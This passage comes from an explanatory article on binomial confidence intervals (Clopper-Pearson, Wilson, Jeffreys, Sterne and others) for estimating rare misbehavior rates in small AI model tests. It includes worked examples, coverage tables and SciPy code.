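The solutions are 1.9% and 19.1%. Each tail is now smaller, so the test rejects more candidates and the interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson one. The Jeffreys interval, which has a Bayesian origin, is nearly the same, at 2.2% to 18.7%.

Mid-P's factor of one half amounts to adding one half to the count every time. It replaces an older method, proposed by W. L. Stevens and others in 1950, that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to smooth out the gaps between whole numbers. The random number shortens the intervals and makes them cover the true rate exactly 95% of the time. But two analysts with the same 3 of 40 would report different intervals because they drew different random numbers, and Cousins and colleagues note that hardly anyone uses the method outside theoretical work.

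Without the random number, coverage can fall below 95%. With 40 trials, the mid-P interval has 98.0% coverage at a true rate of 7% but 92.8% at 7.5%. The interval for zero events ends at 7.2%, so it contains 7% but not 7.5%.

### Shorter intervals that keep the guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson method allows at most 2.5% error on each side, although guaranteeing 95% coverage only requires the total error to be at most 5%. Several statisticians have used this freedom to make the interval shorter. Their methods first choose, for each candidate rate, a set of counts that the test will accept. If every set has a total probability of at least 95%, the interval's coverage is also at least 95%.

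Theodore Sterne's 1954 method accepts counts in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches 95%. At a candidate rate of 7.5%, it accepts the counts from 0 to 6, which have a total probability of 97.2%. The Clopper-Pearson test also accepts 7, because rejecting it would leave a 2.8% error on the high side, above that test's limit of 2.5% for each side. Sterne's test can reject 7 because it limits only the total error, and there is no error on the low side.

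For 3 events in 40 trials, Sterne's interval runs from 2.1% to 19.8%, about one percentage point shorter than the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Exact Confidence Bounds in Discrete Models (2021)* reports a larger difference for 5 events in 20 trials, where Sterne's interval runs from 10.4% to 47.5% and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 8.7% to 49.1%. Sterne's interval was shorter for every possible number of events in 20 trials, but this isn't a general rule.

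Some candidate rates allow more than one choice of counts. With 40 trials and a rate between about 19.4% and 19.9%, the ten counts from 3 to 12 have a total probability of at least 95%, and so do the ten counts from 4 to 13. These rates are in the interval for 3 of 40 only if the method uses the first set, so the upper limit depends on how the method breaks the tie.

Sterne's rule can also leave a gap, because the test may reject some candidates that lie between accepted ones. Edwin Crow changed the rule in 1956 to prevent this. Colin Blyth and Harold Still (1983) worked out which choices give the shortest intervals with more regular limits, and Casella (1986) added a procedure that shortens existing intervals by raising their lower limits as far as the guarantee allows. The resulting Blyth-Still-Casella interval has no closed formula, and a program has to work out the limits for all possible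 counts together.

These methods are "shortest" in the sense that they minimize the sum of the interval lengths over all n + 1 possible counts, as *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions (2023)* explains. They may not give the shortest interval for the count that testers observed.

The gain is useful for rare behaviors. In a comment on Brown and colleagues, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta calculated that with 25 trials, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, whose coverage never falls below 95%, was still shorter on average than the Wilson interval when the true rate was below 10%.

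Shortening the interval this way means that one limit quoted alone no longer has the usual 97.5% confidence. Each Clopper-Pearson limit has it, because the true rate is above the upper limit less than 2.5% of the time and below the lower limit less than 2.5% of the time. Sterne's lower limit for 3 of 40 is the rate at which 3 or more events have a probability of 5%, so it uses the whole error allowance on one side.

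People normally expect a 90% interval to lie inside the 95% interval from the same data, a property called nesting. Thulin notes that the Blyth-Still-Casella interval doesn't always have this property. In 2000 Helge Blaker proposed an exact interval that is nested and always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval, though it is wider than the Blyth-Still-Casella interval.

Even when a method's intervals are nested, a limit can stay the same as the confidence level changes. Sterne's upper limit for 3 of 40, for example, is 19.8% at both the 94% and 95% levels. The limit depends on a test whose p-value is the total probability of all counts no more likely than the observed one. At a candidate rate just below the limit, a count of 13 is slightly less likely than 3, so the p-value includes it. Just above the limit, 13 is more likely than 3 and no longer included, so the p-value drops from 7.0%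 to 4.8%. Every confidence level between 93.0% and 95.2% therefore gives the same upper limit.

In *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions*, Thulin and Zwanzig (2014) prove that such jumps affect a broad class of these intervals, including Sterne's and Blaker's. They also found a case in which more data made the interval wider. In a test that runs until it reaches a set number of events, the 90% Blaker interval is 36.0% to 62.3% after 19 events in 38 trials and 36.2% to 62.7% after 20 events in 40 trials, although the observed rate is 50% in both.

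The Clopper-Pearson interval has none of these problems. Thulin and Zwanzig prove that it is also the shortest exact interval among those that limit the error to 2.5% on each side and whose limits never fall as the count rises. A shorter interval with guaranteed coverage has to allow more than 2.5% error on one side.

The table gives the 95% limits for 3 of 40 and each method's coverage at three true rates, all with 40 trials.

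| Interval | Limits for 3 of 40 | Coverage at 0.44% | Coverage at 2% | Coverage at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 2.6% to 19.9% | 83.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| Agresti-Coull | 1.9% to 20.6% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.6% to 20.4% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Mid-P | 1.9% to 19.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 92.8% |
| Sterne | 2.1% to 19.8% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 97.2% |

### Computing both intervals in Python

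SciPy, a free Python library for scientific computing, includes both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson interval. It calls the second one "exact":

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

result = binomtest(k=3, n=40)
result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")  # 0.0258 to 0.1986
result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")   # 0.0157 to 0.2039
```

Naming the arguments, as here, is safest because SciPy takes the confidence level before the method. Bowyer and colleagues print a similar snippet for language-model tests, but it passes the method first, which causes an error. Adding `alternative="less"` to the `binomtest` call gives a one-sided upper bound, which is 18.3% for 3 of 40 with the exact method.

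## How does the Jeffreys interval work, and how much does its prior matter?

The Jeffreys interval starts from a prior belief about the true rate and updates it with the observed count. For 3 events in 40 trials, the interval runs from 2.2% to 18.7%. The Jeffreys prior has little influence on this result because it counts for as much as one extra trial. A prior built from an earlier model's results can have far more influence.

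### Updating a beta prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each possible rate by the probability of the observed count at that rate, then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The calculation is simplest when the prior is a beta distribution. With parameters a and b, its density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The binomial probability of k events in n trials is proportional to pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the updated distribution, called the posterior, is also a beta distribution:

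Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(k + a, n − k + b)

The prior's parameters act like extra data, adding *a* events and *b* non-events to the real counts. The posterior mean is (*k* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). After 3 events in 40 trials, the posterior is Beta(3.5, 37.5), with a mean of 8.5%. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

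k, n = 3, 40
a, b = 0.5, 0.5   # Jeffreys prior; use 1, 1 for a uniform prior
beta(k + a, n - k + b).interval(0.95)   # 0.0216 to 0.1868
```

An alternative is the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior. Brown and colleagues found that it is harder to compute and has worse coverage.

### The principle behind the Jeffreys prior

When an analyst uses a uniform prior to express ignorance, the result depends on which quantity the prior is applied to. Applied to the rate per run, the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Suppose a tester cares about the chance of at least one event in ten runs. Beta(1, 1) gives a 93% probability that this chance is above one half, whereas a uniform prior on the ten-run chance itself gives 50%.

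In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that avoids this conflict. The rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the unknown quantity. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that applying the rule to a transformed quantity gives the same prior, transformed in the same way. In the ten-run example, the tester therefore gets 83% whichever quantity they start from.

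The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is n/(p(1 − p)) for n trials with a true rate of p. That square root is one divided by the standard error of the observed rate, so the prior has a higher density near 0 and 100%, where a test can measure the rate more precisely. It gives a 6.4% probability to rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. Both priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, so neither reflects an expectation that misbehavior is rare.

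Statisticians have proposed other default priors. *Distribution-free Bayesian analyses with the DFBA statistical package* calls the uniform prior the least informative because it has the highest Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a continuous quantity, though, entropy also depends on the scale. *Methods for calculating credible intervals for ratios of beta distributions* describes Kerman's proposal to use Beta(1/3, 1/3), which puts about half of the posterior on each side of the observed rate. For 3 of 40, that prior gives an interval from 2.0% to 18.2%.

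Another objection is that the Jeffreys prior depends on how testers planned the experiment. Cousins and colleagues report that the statistician Seymour Geisser preferred the uniform prior because the Jeffreys prior violates the likelihood principle. Under that principle, two experiments must support the same conclusions if the probabilities of their data have the same ratio at every possible rate. Suppose testers had planned to stop at the third event, which came on trial 40. That plan changes the Fisher information, so Jeffreys's rule gives an interval from 1.6% to 17.1% for the same 3 events in 40 trials.

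### Why a Bayesian interval can have good coverage

If true rates were distributed according to the prior, 95% credible intervals would contain them 95% of the time on average. This follows from Bayes' rule, because among all experiments that gave a particular count, the true rates would be distributed like the posterior for that count.

In their main simulations of single-model results, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and built credible intervals with the same uniform prior, which guaranteed correct average coverage. Their checks with other distributions are more informative. When the true rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%, the credible intervals were too wide in small tests, but this problem faded fairly quickly with more data.

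The Jeffreys interval also does well when the true rates don't follow its own prior. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports a mean coverage of 95.1% for the 95% interval with 20 trials. The reason is its close relationship with the Clopper-Pearson interval. For 3 of 40, the limits of the two intervals come from these distributions:

| Interval | Distribution for the lower limit | Distribution for the upper limit |
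|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | Beta(3, 38) | Beta(4, 37) |
| Jeffreys | Beta(3.5, 37.5) | Beta(3.5, 37.5) |

Raising a beta distribution's first parameter, or lowering its second, shifts it toward higher rates. The Jeffreys lower limit is therefore higher than the Clopper-Pearson lower limit, and its upper limit is lower, so the Jeffreys interval lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval for every count.

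In Bayesian terms, the Clopper-Pearson method uses a different prior for each limit. It adds one non-event when computing the lower limit and one event when computing the upper limit, whereas the Jeffreys prior adds half an event and half a non-event for both limits. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* notes that, when tests find no infected animals, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit corresponds to a prior belief that every animal is infected. The authors call this "curiously pessimistic" and say it is consistent with the method being known as conservative.

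The mid-P method makes a similar compromise by counting half the probability of the observed result. It averages two tail probabilities and then solves for the rate. Brown and colleagues argued that its upper limit is the average of two Clopper-Pearson limits, and that the Jeffreys limit is close to that average. Thulin points out that averaging the probabilities before solving is not the same as averaging the two solutions. For 3 events in 40 trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper limits for 2 and 3 events are 16.9% and 20.4%. Their average is 18.7%, which matches the Jeffreys limit, but the mid-P limit is 19.1%.

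The two methods are still close, and Thulin agrees that the Jeffreys interval works like a less cautious Clopper-Pearson interval. He found that in large samples, the Clopper-Pearson interval is on average about 1/n wider than either the Jeffreys or the Wilson interval. For 3 misbehaviors in 40 trials, it is 2.3 percentage points wider than the Jeffreys interval.

### Priors that match frequentist coverage

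In a comment printed with Brown and colleagues' article, Malay Ghosh gave a more general reason for the interval's good coverage. The Jeffreys prior is probability-matching, which means that its one-sided credible bounds have approximately their stated coverage. For a single unknown quantity, it is the only prior for which the gap between actual and stated coverage shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of trials, n, grows. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers proved this in 1963 for continuous data.

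Ghosh's intuitive explanation starts with the mean of a normal distribution whose variance is known. With a uniform prior on the mean, credible bounds and confidence bounds are identical. The variance of an observed rate p̂ depends on the true rate, but arcsin(√p̂) has nearly the same variance at every true rate and is roughly normal in large samples. A uniform prior on the arcsin scale should therefore give credible bounds close to the confidence bounds, and converting that prior back to the rate scale gives the Jeffreys prior.

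Counts complicate the result because coverage jumps as the true rate changes, and the jumps shrink only as fast as 1/√n. In their reply, Brown and colleagues separated these jumps from the smooth trend in coverage. In that trend, the Jeffreys interval matches the nominal level on each side, and they believed that mid-P does too. The Wald and Wilson intervals do not, although their errors on the two sides largely cancel when the intervals are used as two-sided.

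Ghosh nevertheless doubted that this problem especially needed a matching prior. He suggested that any Beta(a, a) prior would do, because each one moves the estimate from the observed rate toward 50%. As evidence, he noted that the Jeffreys prior and Beta(2, 2), which corresponds to the Agresti-Coull interval, seem to center the interval equally well, even though the Jeffreys prior is lowest at 50% and Beta(2, 2) is highest there.

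For rare behavior, the choice of prior matters more than this suggests. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives a credible interval of 3.9% to 22.1% for 3 of 40, noticeably higher than the Jeffreys interval at both ends. Even after no events in 40 trials, its lower limit is 0.57%, so the interval would never cover a true rate of 0.5%. The Agresti-Coull interval avoids this only because its lower limit after no events is negative.

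### Repairs at zero and one event

The Jeffreys prior has the same fault on a much smaller scale. After no events in 40 trials, the 2.5th percentile of the posterior is 0.0012%, so an interval starting there would always miss a lower true rate. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lower limit to zero when there are no events. Software that takes both limits directly from the posterior omits this correction. For example, with the uniform prior, Bowyer and colleagues' code gives a lower limit of 0.06% for 0 of 40.

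Two sharp drops in coverage remain. After no events in 40 trials, the upper limit is 6.05%, but a model with that true rate has an 8.2% chance of producing no events. Coverage therefore drops from 96.8% to 88.6% when the true rate passes this limit. Coverage also drops to 89.7% when the true rate is just below 0.27%, the lower limit after 1 event, because any event then puts the whole interval above the true rate.

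Running more trials only moves these drops to lower rates. With 250 trials, the upper limit for zero events is about 1%, and Thulin found that coverage falls to about 88% at some true rate between 1% and 99%.

Brown and colleagues' modified Jeffreys interval makes two further changes:

- After no events, the upper limit becomes the Clopper-Pearson limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 40 trials, this raises it from 6.05% to 8.8%.
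- After 1 event, the lower limit becomes zero.

They make the corresponding changes when all or all but one of the trials are events. With 40 trials, the repairs raise coverage from 92.8% to 97.2% at a true rate of 7.5%, and from 89.7% to 99.5% at a true rate of 0.27%. The repairs don't change the interval for 3 events in 40 trials.

The authors call the change after 1 event ad hoc, and in their reply they admit that their correction to the Jeffreys interval lacks the fundamental motivation of their Wilson correction. The changed interval also includes zero, which is odd because a model that has misbehaved once can't have a true rate of zero. In his comment, George Casella mentions another lower limit for 1 event, 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which is 0.13% for 40 trials. That limit would also remove the drop, because a true rate below 0.13% produces no events at least 95% of the time.

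Neither repair helps at somewhat higher rates. With 40 trials, the interval for 1 event ends just below 11.1%, and coverage at a true rate of 11.1% is 91.7%. Corcoran and Mehta objected to the Jeffreys interval partly because its coverage can be too low for true rates between 5% and 20%.

### How far the prior moves the limits

Testers often have results from an earlier model. Suppose the earlier model misbehaved in 2 of 100 trials of the same test. Adding those results to the Jeffreys prior gives Beta(2.5, 98.5), which treats the old trials as if they had come from the new model. A more cautious analyst might count each old trial as a quarter of a trial, which gives Beta(1, 25). The table compares the resulting 95% intervals, without the boundary repairs. The last column gives the posterior probability that the true rate is above 10% after the new model misbehaves in 3 of 40 trials.

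| Prior | Interval for 1 of 40 | Interval for 3 of 40 | Probability of a rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.3% to 11.1% | 2.2% to 18.7% | 32% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.6% to 12.9% | 2.7% to 19.9% | 40% |
| Earlier model, quarter weight, Beta(1, 25) | 0.4% to 8.3% | 1.7% to 12.9% | 10% |
| Earlier model, full weight, Beta(2.5, 98.5) | 0.6% to 5.6% | 1.4% to 7.6% | 0.2% |

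Replacing the Jeffreys prior with the uniform prior raises the upper limit by 1.2 percentage points for 3 of 40 and 1.8 points for 1 of 40. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) similarly found that the two priors perform almost identically for true rates between 2.5% and 97.5%, though it tested 68% intervals. The choice of prior matters more when there is only one event, where the lower limit roughly doubles from 0.27% to 0.60%, and for the upper limit when there are no events.

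The earlier model's results have a much larger effect. At full weight, they lower the upper limit for 3 of 40 from 18.7% to 7.6%, barely above the observed rate of 7.5%. The prior contributes the equivalent of 101 trials and the new test only 40, so the earlier results largely determine the upper limit. At quarter weight, the upper limit is 12.9%.

### Can a prior hide an assumption that misbehavior is rare?

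Before any trials of the new model, the full-weight prior gives a probability below 0.1% that its rate exceeds 10%. If training has made the new model worse and its true rate is 10%, the 95% credible interval will contain that rate in only 21% of 40-trial tests. If a report gives "at most 7.6%" without stating the prior, readers could easily think the figure is based only on trials of the new model.

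Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the error bars depend on the benchmark results rather than on beliefs about the model. They accept that an informative prior can give shorter intervals, but warn that the best performance requires knowing the true prior information, which is usually unavailable or unreliable. An arbitrarily chosen prior can also bias the result.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, defend informative priors for tests that find no events, concluding that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They argue that informative priors represent the available information, while different noninformative priors can lead to conflicting advice. Choosing a noninformative prior and an upper bound to be conservative may also backfire when someone uses the results in later predictions or decisions.

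An analyst can state an informative prior, and readers who disagree can change it and recalculate. In the example, the crucial assumption is how much weight to give the old model's results as evidence about the new one. Reducing that weight to a quarter raises coverage from 21% to 92% when the true rate is 10%. With results from several earlier models, a hierarchical model could estimate the weight from how much their rates differ. With only one earlier model, the analyst has to judge the weight, and should report the interval at several weights alongside the one from the Jeffreys or uniform prior.

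## Which interval should be reported for a few events in a few dozen trials?

The Wilson interval is a good default for a result such as 3 of 40. Its coverage is close to 95% at most low true rates, and a short formula gives its limits. The Clopper-Pearson interval is better when coverage must be guaranteed to be at least 95%. For 3 of 40, the limits of the two intervals differ by at most about one percentage point.

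### Coverage and width at low true rates

The table gives the exact coverage of 95% intervals from 40 trials. The last column averages the coverage over all true rates from 0 to 10%.

| Interval | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | Average, 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 18.2% | 33.1% | 55.3% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 73% |
| Wilson | 98.3% | 93.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 98.3% | 93.9% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 97.0% | 96% |
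| Credible, uniform prior | 81.8% | 93.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 94% |
| Agresti-Coull | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% | 98% |

Small differences between single cells mean little, because coverage can jump when the true rate changes slightly. The Jeffreys interval covers a true rate of 5% in 98.6% of experiments but a true rate of 4.9% in only 95.5%, because the interval for 5 events starts at 4.93% and so excludes 4.9%.

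Coverage can also be well below the average at some true rates. Wilson's coverage falls to 83.8% just below a true rate of 0.44%, and the Jeffreys interval's falls to 88.6% just above 6.05%. The uniform-prior interval never contains a true rate of 0.05%, because its lower limit is 0.06% even after no events. The Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage for every true rate up to 10%, but only Clopper-Pearson guarantees this at higher rates too.

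Intervals with higher coverage are usually wider. At a true rate of 2%, the average width over repeated 40-trial experiments is 9.4 percentage points for Jeffreys, 11.4 for Wilson, 11.9 for Clopper-Pearson and 13.1 for Agresti-Coull, counting only the part of each interval above zero. At 10%, the widths are 18.0, 18.6, 20.3 and 19.8 points, in the same order. Clopper-Pearson, which guarantees its stated coverage, is on average about half a point wider than Wilson at a true rate of 2% and less than two points wider at 10%.

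### The 2001 dispute over guaranteed coverage

Brown and colleagues recommended either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and treated the choice between them as a matter of taste. For larger samples, they found both comparable to the Agresti-Coull interval, which they recommended because it is the simplest to present. They called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice in practice, unless the user requires at least 95% coverage at every true rate.

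Their comparison averages interval widths over all true rates from 0 to 100%, and on that average the extra width of the Agresti-Coull interval starts to shrink above about 30 trials. But with 40 trials and a true rate of 2%, it is still wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval, so its main advantage for rare behavior is that it is easy to calculate by hand.

In comments printed with the article, Agresti and Coull largely agreed with the recommendations. They preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and their own for elementary teaching. They also thought a fair comparison should use the repaired versions of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, since Brown and colleagues recommended repairing them near zero. The repairs reduced those intervals' advantage in width but removed it only in samples of fewer than 10.

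Casella objected to any interval whose coverage can fall below its stated level, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" He saw no need to accept lower coverage in exchange for a simple formula, since a computer can find the shortest interval that maintains the stated coverage. Corcoran and Mehta argued that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little, just as a fortune teller who is right more often than promised is preferable to one who is right less often.

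Brown and colleagues replied that stated coverage of 95% should mean approximately 95%, as it does in most of modern statistics. Most statistical models only approximate reality, so the coverage calculated from them is also approximate. Brown and colleagues granted that the binomial model sometimes holds very precisely and is then an exception.

This reply has some merit for tests of AI models, because even the Clopper-Pearson interval loses its coverage guarantee if the trials are related or some labels are wrong. But those problems don't justify choosing a formula that adds its own shortfall in coverage, particularly when that shortfall is easy to avoid.

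The two sides also disagreed about whether the extra length of exact intervals mattered. Corcoran and Mehta compared two shorter exact intervals with the recommended intervals at 25 trials. Of the recommended intervals, only the Jeffreys interval was shorter than the exact ones at every true rate, by at most 2.5 percentage points, at a true rate of 50%. They called most of the differences negligible. Brown and colleagues replied that the exact intervals could be about 8% longer than Jeffreys intervals, or 10% longer than Wilson intervals, which they did not consider negligible.

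Corcoran and Mehta found that one of their exact intervals was shorter on average than Wilson's when the true rate was below 10%. Sterne's method, which is also exact, gives similar results with 40 trials. Its interval for 3 events in 40 trials is only 0.4 percentage points wider than Wilson's, and its coverage ranges from 95.2% to 99.3% at the five true rates in the table. However, it requires special software, and its limits behave irregularly.

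There are also compromises. Thomas Santner, another commentator, took a guaranteed interval for 50 trials and lowered its stated level to 93.5%, which brought its average coverage to about 95%. Brown and colleagues thought this needlessly complicated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes software for small AI evaluations. Its default methods are meant to give coverage slightly above the stated level, and it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 trials.

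Whether a guarantee is worth having depends on how people will use the interval. A laboratory that publishes hundreds of intervals may be satisfied if about 95% of them contain the true rate. That share depends on the models' true rates, though, and would be low if many of them were just below 0.44%. A regulator deciding about one model gains nothing from good coverage on other models, so it has more reason to want a guarantee for every possible rate.

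### A simulation for language-model tests

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods in simulated tests of a single language model. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. For each test, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Repeating the procedure with five random seeds changed these frequencies by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

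With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A nominal 92.5% interval would multiply the standard error by 1.78, not 1.96. The Wald and bootstrap intervals were also wider than their coverage required. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior credible interval did well even in small tests. The paper recommends either one and describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as too wide in practice.

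Few of the simulated true rates are low enough to represent rare misbehavior. Of 100 rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, only about 2 would be below 2%. Rates near 100% are just as difficult for a symmetric method, but only about a fifth of the draws would be within 10 points of either end. The reported average therefore mostly describes common events. With 100 trials, the Wald interval's exact coverage is 86.6% at a true rate of 2% and 63.3% at 1%.

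Among the other distributions the paper tested, the one with the lowest rates was centered on 17%, with about 95% of its rates between 11% and 24%. Separate runs fixed the model's accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each, and showed much the same pattern. By symmetry, the results for 95% accuracy also apply to a 5% misbehavior rate, the lowest these checks cover. At that rate with 30 trials, exact coverage is 78.2% for the Wald interval and 93.9% for the Wilson interval.

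The advice to use the Wilson interval still holds at most lower rates, as the table for 40 trials shows, but a uniform-prior interval is no longer just as good. With 40 trials and a true rate of 0.5%, the uniform-prior interval's coverage is only 81.8%, because the interval for a single event starts above 0.5%.

The paper's title warns against normal-based intervals with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". The paper gives no exact cutoff, on the grounds that the number needed depends heavily on context. For rare events, a few hundred is often too few, because coverage depends mainly on the expected number of events.

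Very small tests need similar caution because the Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below the nominal level. With 3 runs and a true rate of 6%, the 95% interval for 1 event starts at 6.1% and misses the true rate, so coverage is only 83.1%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson intervals for agents that testers run only a few times, but it is too optimistic in stating that coverage is near the nominal level even with 3 runs and success rates near 0 or 1. Wilson is still far better than Wald here.

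### Precision relative to the rate

An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. A margin of plus or minus 5 percentage points gives a reasonable estimate when the true rate is 40%, but when the true rate is 2%, the range runs from below zero to 7%. That doesn't distinguish a model that almost never misbehaves from one that misbehaves about once in 15 runs. For this margin at a 2% rate, the usual sample-size formula gives only 31 trials, and more than half of such tests would produce no events.

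McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, divide the margin of error, which is half the interval's width, by the rate. A margin of 1 point at a rate of 2% is a relative margin of 0.5, or plus or minus 50% of the rate. They recommend planning for a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5, and treat anything above 1 as unacceptable. For 3 events in 40 trials, the Wilson interval's margin of error is 8.6 points, which is 1.15 times the observed rate of 7.5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval's relative margin is 1.25.

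To plan a test, they start from the Wald margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/n). Setting it equal to a relative margin r times the expected rate p, and solving for the number of trials, gives

n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p)

With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, this formula gives the following numbers of trials, rounded up:

| Expected true rate | Plus or minus 100% | Plus or minus 50% | Plus or minus 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
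| 10% | 35 | 139 | 554 |
| 5% | 73 | 292 | 1,168 |
| 2% | 189 | 753 | 3,012 |
| 1% | 381 | 1,522 | 6,085 |
| 0.5% | 765 | 3,058 | 12,232 |

Multiplying both sides of the formula by p gives the expected number of events, np, which is about 3.84/r² when p is small. A relative margin of 50% therefore requires about 15 expected events, and a margin of 25% requires about 61, however rare the behavior is. Forty trials give a margin of 50% or less only if the true rate is about 28% or higher.

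McGrath and Burke give an example from a COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which 8 of 21,720 vaccinated participants caught the disease after their second dose. Despite the large sample, the Wald interval's relative margin is 0.69, because there were only 8 cases.

The formula uses the Wald interval because that makes it easy to solve for n, but testers can report another interval afterward. If 753 trials produce 15 events, the Wilson interval runs from 1.2% to 3.3%, close to the planned precision. The harder problem is that the formula requires a guess at the event rate. If testers expect 5% and run 292 trials, but the true rate is 2%, they can expect only about 6 events and a relative margin of about 80%.

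McGrath and Burke found that the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals perform fairly similarly when the margin of error is at most half the true rate. At a true rate of 10%, none of the four consistently achieved that margin with fewer than about 140 trials. The choice of interval therefore matters most when there are too few trials for a precise estimate.

They nevertheless rate Wilson best overall, because it needed the fewest trials to meet their targets for coverage and precision. At a true rate of 1%, for instance, they required coverage between 93% and 97% and a relative margin of at most 0.75. Wilson met both conditions from about 740 trials onward, Agresti-Coull from 1,200, Clopper-Pearson from 2,000 and Wald from 2,800. They count coverage above 97% as a failure, so they partly assume the answer to the 2001 dispute and penalize Clopper-Pearson for extra coverage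 that some readers may not mind.

Another of their comparisons overstates how many trials Clopper-Pearson needs. For an expected rate of 10% and a relative margin of 0.4, they calculate about 300 trials for Clopper-Pearson and 220 for Wilson. But their Clopper-Pearson formula limits the distance from the rate to the farther end of the interval, while their Wilson formula limits half the width. If the margin is average half-width for both, Clopper-Pearson needs about 240 trials, according to their tables.

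### Choosing for the purpose

Wilson intervals are usually the best choice for a table comparing many models or scenarios, because the reader wants a fair picture of the uncertainty in each row, and occasional coverage somewhat below 95% does little harm. The Jeffreys interval works almost as well, particularly if the analyst also wants to state probabilities for the true rate. The table should include the counts so that readers can compute other intervals.

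If others will rely on a safety claim, its interval should have guaranteed coverage. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson method at the 99% level to bound the probability that a model produces harmful output. Sterne's interval and other short exact intervals also guarantee two-sided coverage. But Clopper-Pearson is safer if readers may quote one limit by itself, because each of its limits has its own error guarantee.

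A one-sided bound is appropriate when only one direction matters to the decision and the testers chose that direction before seeing the results. A developer who must show that the misbehavior rate is below some threshold needs an upper bound, which is 18.3% for 3 events in 40 trials with the Clopper-Pearson method. A researcher who wants to show that a failure is more than a rare accident needs a lower bound, which is 2.1% for the same data. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, but the two together form only a 90% interval.

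The method matters more for one-sided bounds, because errors on one side cannot offset errors on the other. With 40 trials and a true rate of 9.5%, a 95% Jeffreys upper bound is too low in 9.6% of experiments, nearly twice the permitted 5%. A Wilson upper bound is too low in 6.7% of experiments when the true rate is 10.5%. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is too low in at most 5% of experiments, whatever the true rate. Brown and colleagues declined to say whether two-sided intervals should also be accurate on each side, but suggested that this may be necessary when people will use the limits separately.

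*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a one-sided bound appropriately. Its system answers a question only when the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, and it needs an upper limit on the error rate among the answers it accepts. The paper considers the Clopper-Pearson bound and Hoeffding's bound, which adds a margin to the observed error rate based only on the number of accepted answers and the confidence level. For 3 errors in 40 accepted answers, the 95% upper bound is 18.3% with Clopper-Pearson and 26.9% with Hoeffding. Both bounds have guaranteed coverage, but Hoeffding's margin is needlessly large when errors are rare because it does not shrink with the observed rate.

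## What can be said when the behavior never appeared?

If none of 40 trials shows the misbehavior, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 7.2%. A quick approximation called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of trials, which gives 7.5%. A test with no misbehavior is weak evidence that the behavior never happens. A model with a true rate of 2% would show none in 45% of 40-trial tests.

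### The rule of three

If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the behavior never appears in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 7.2% for 40 trials. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no cases in that many trials would be less than 5%.

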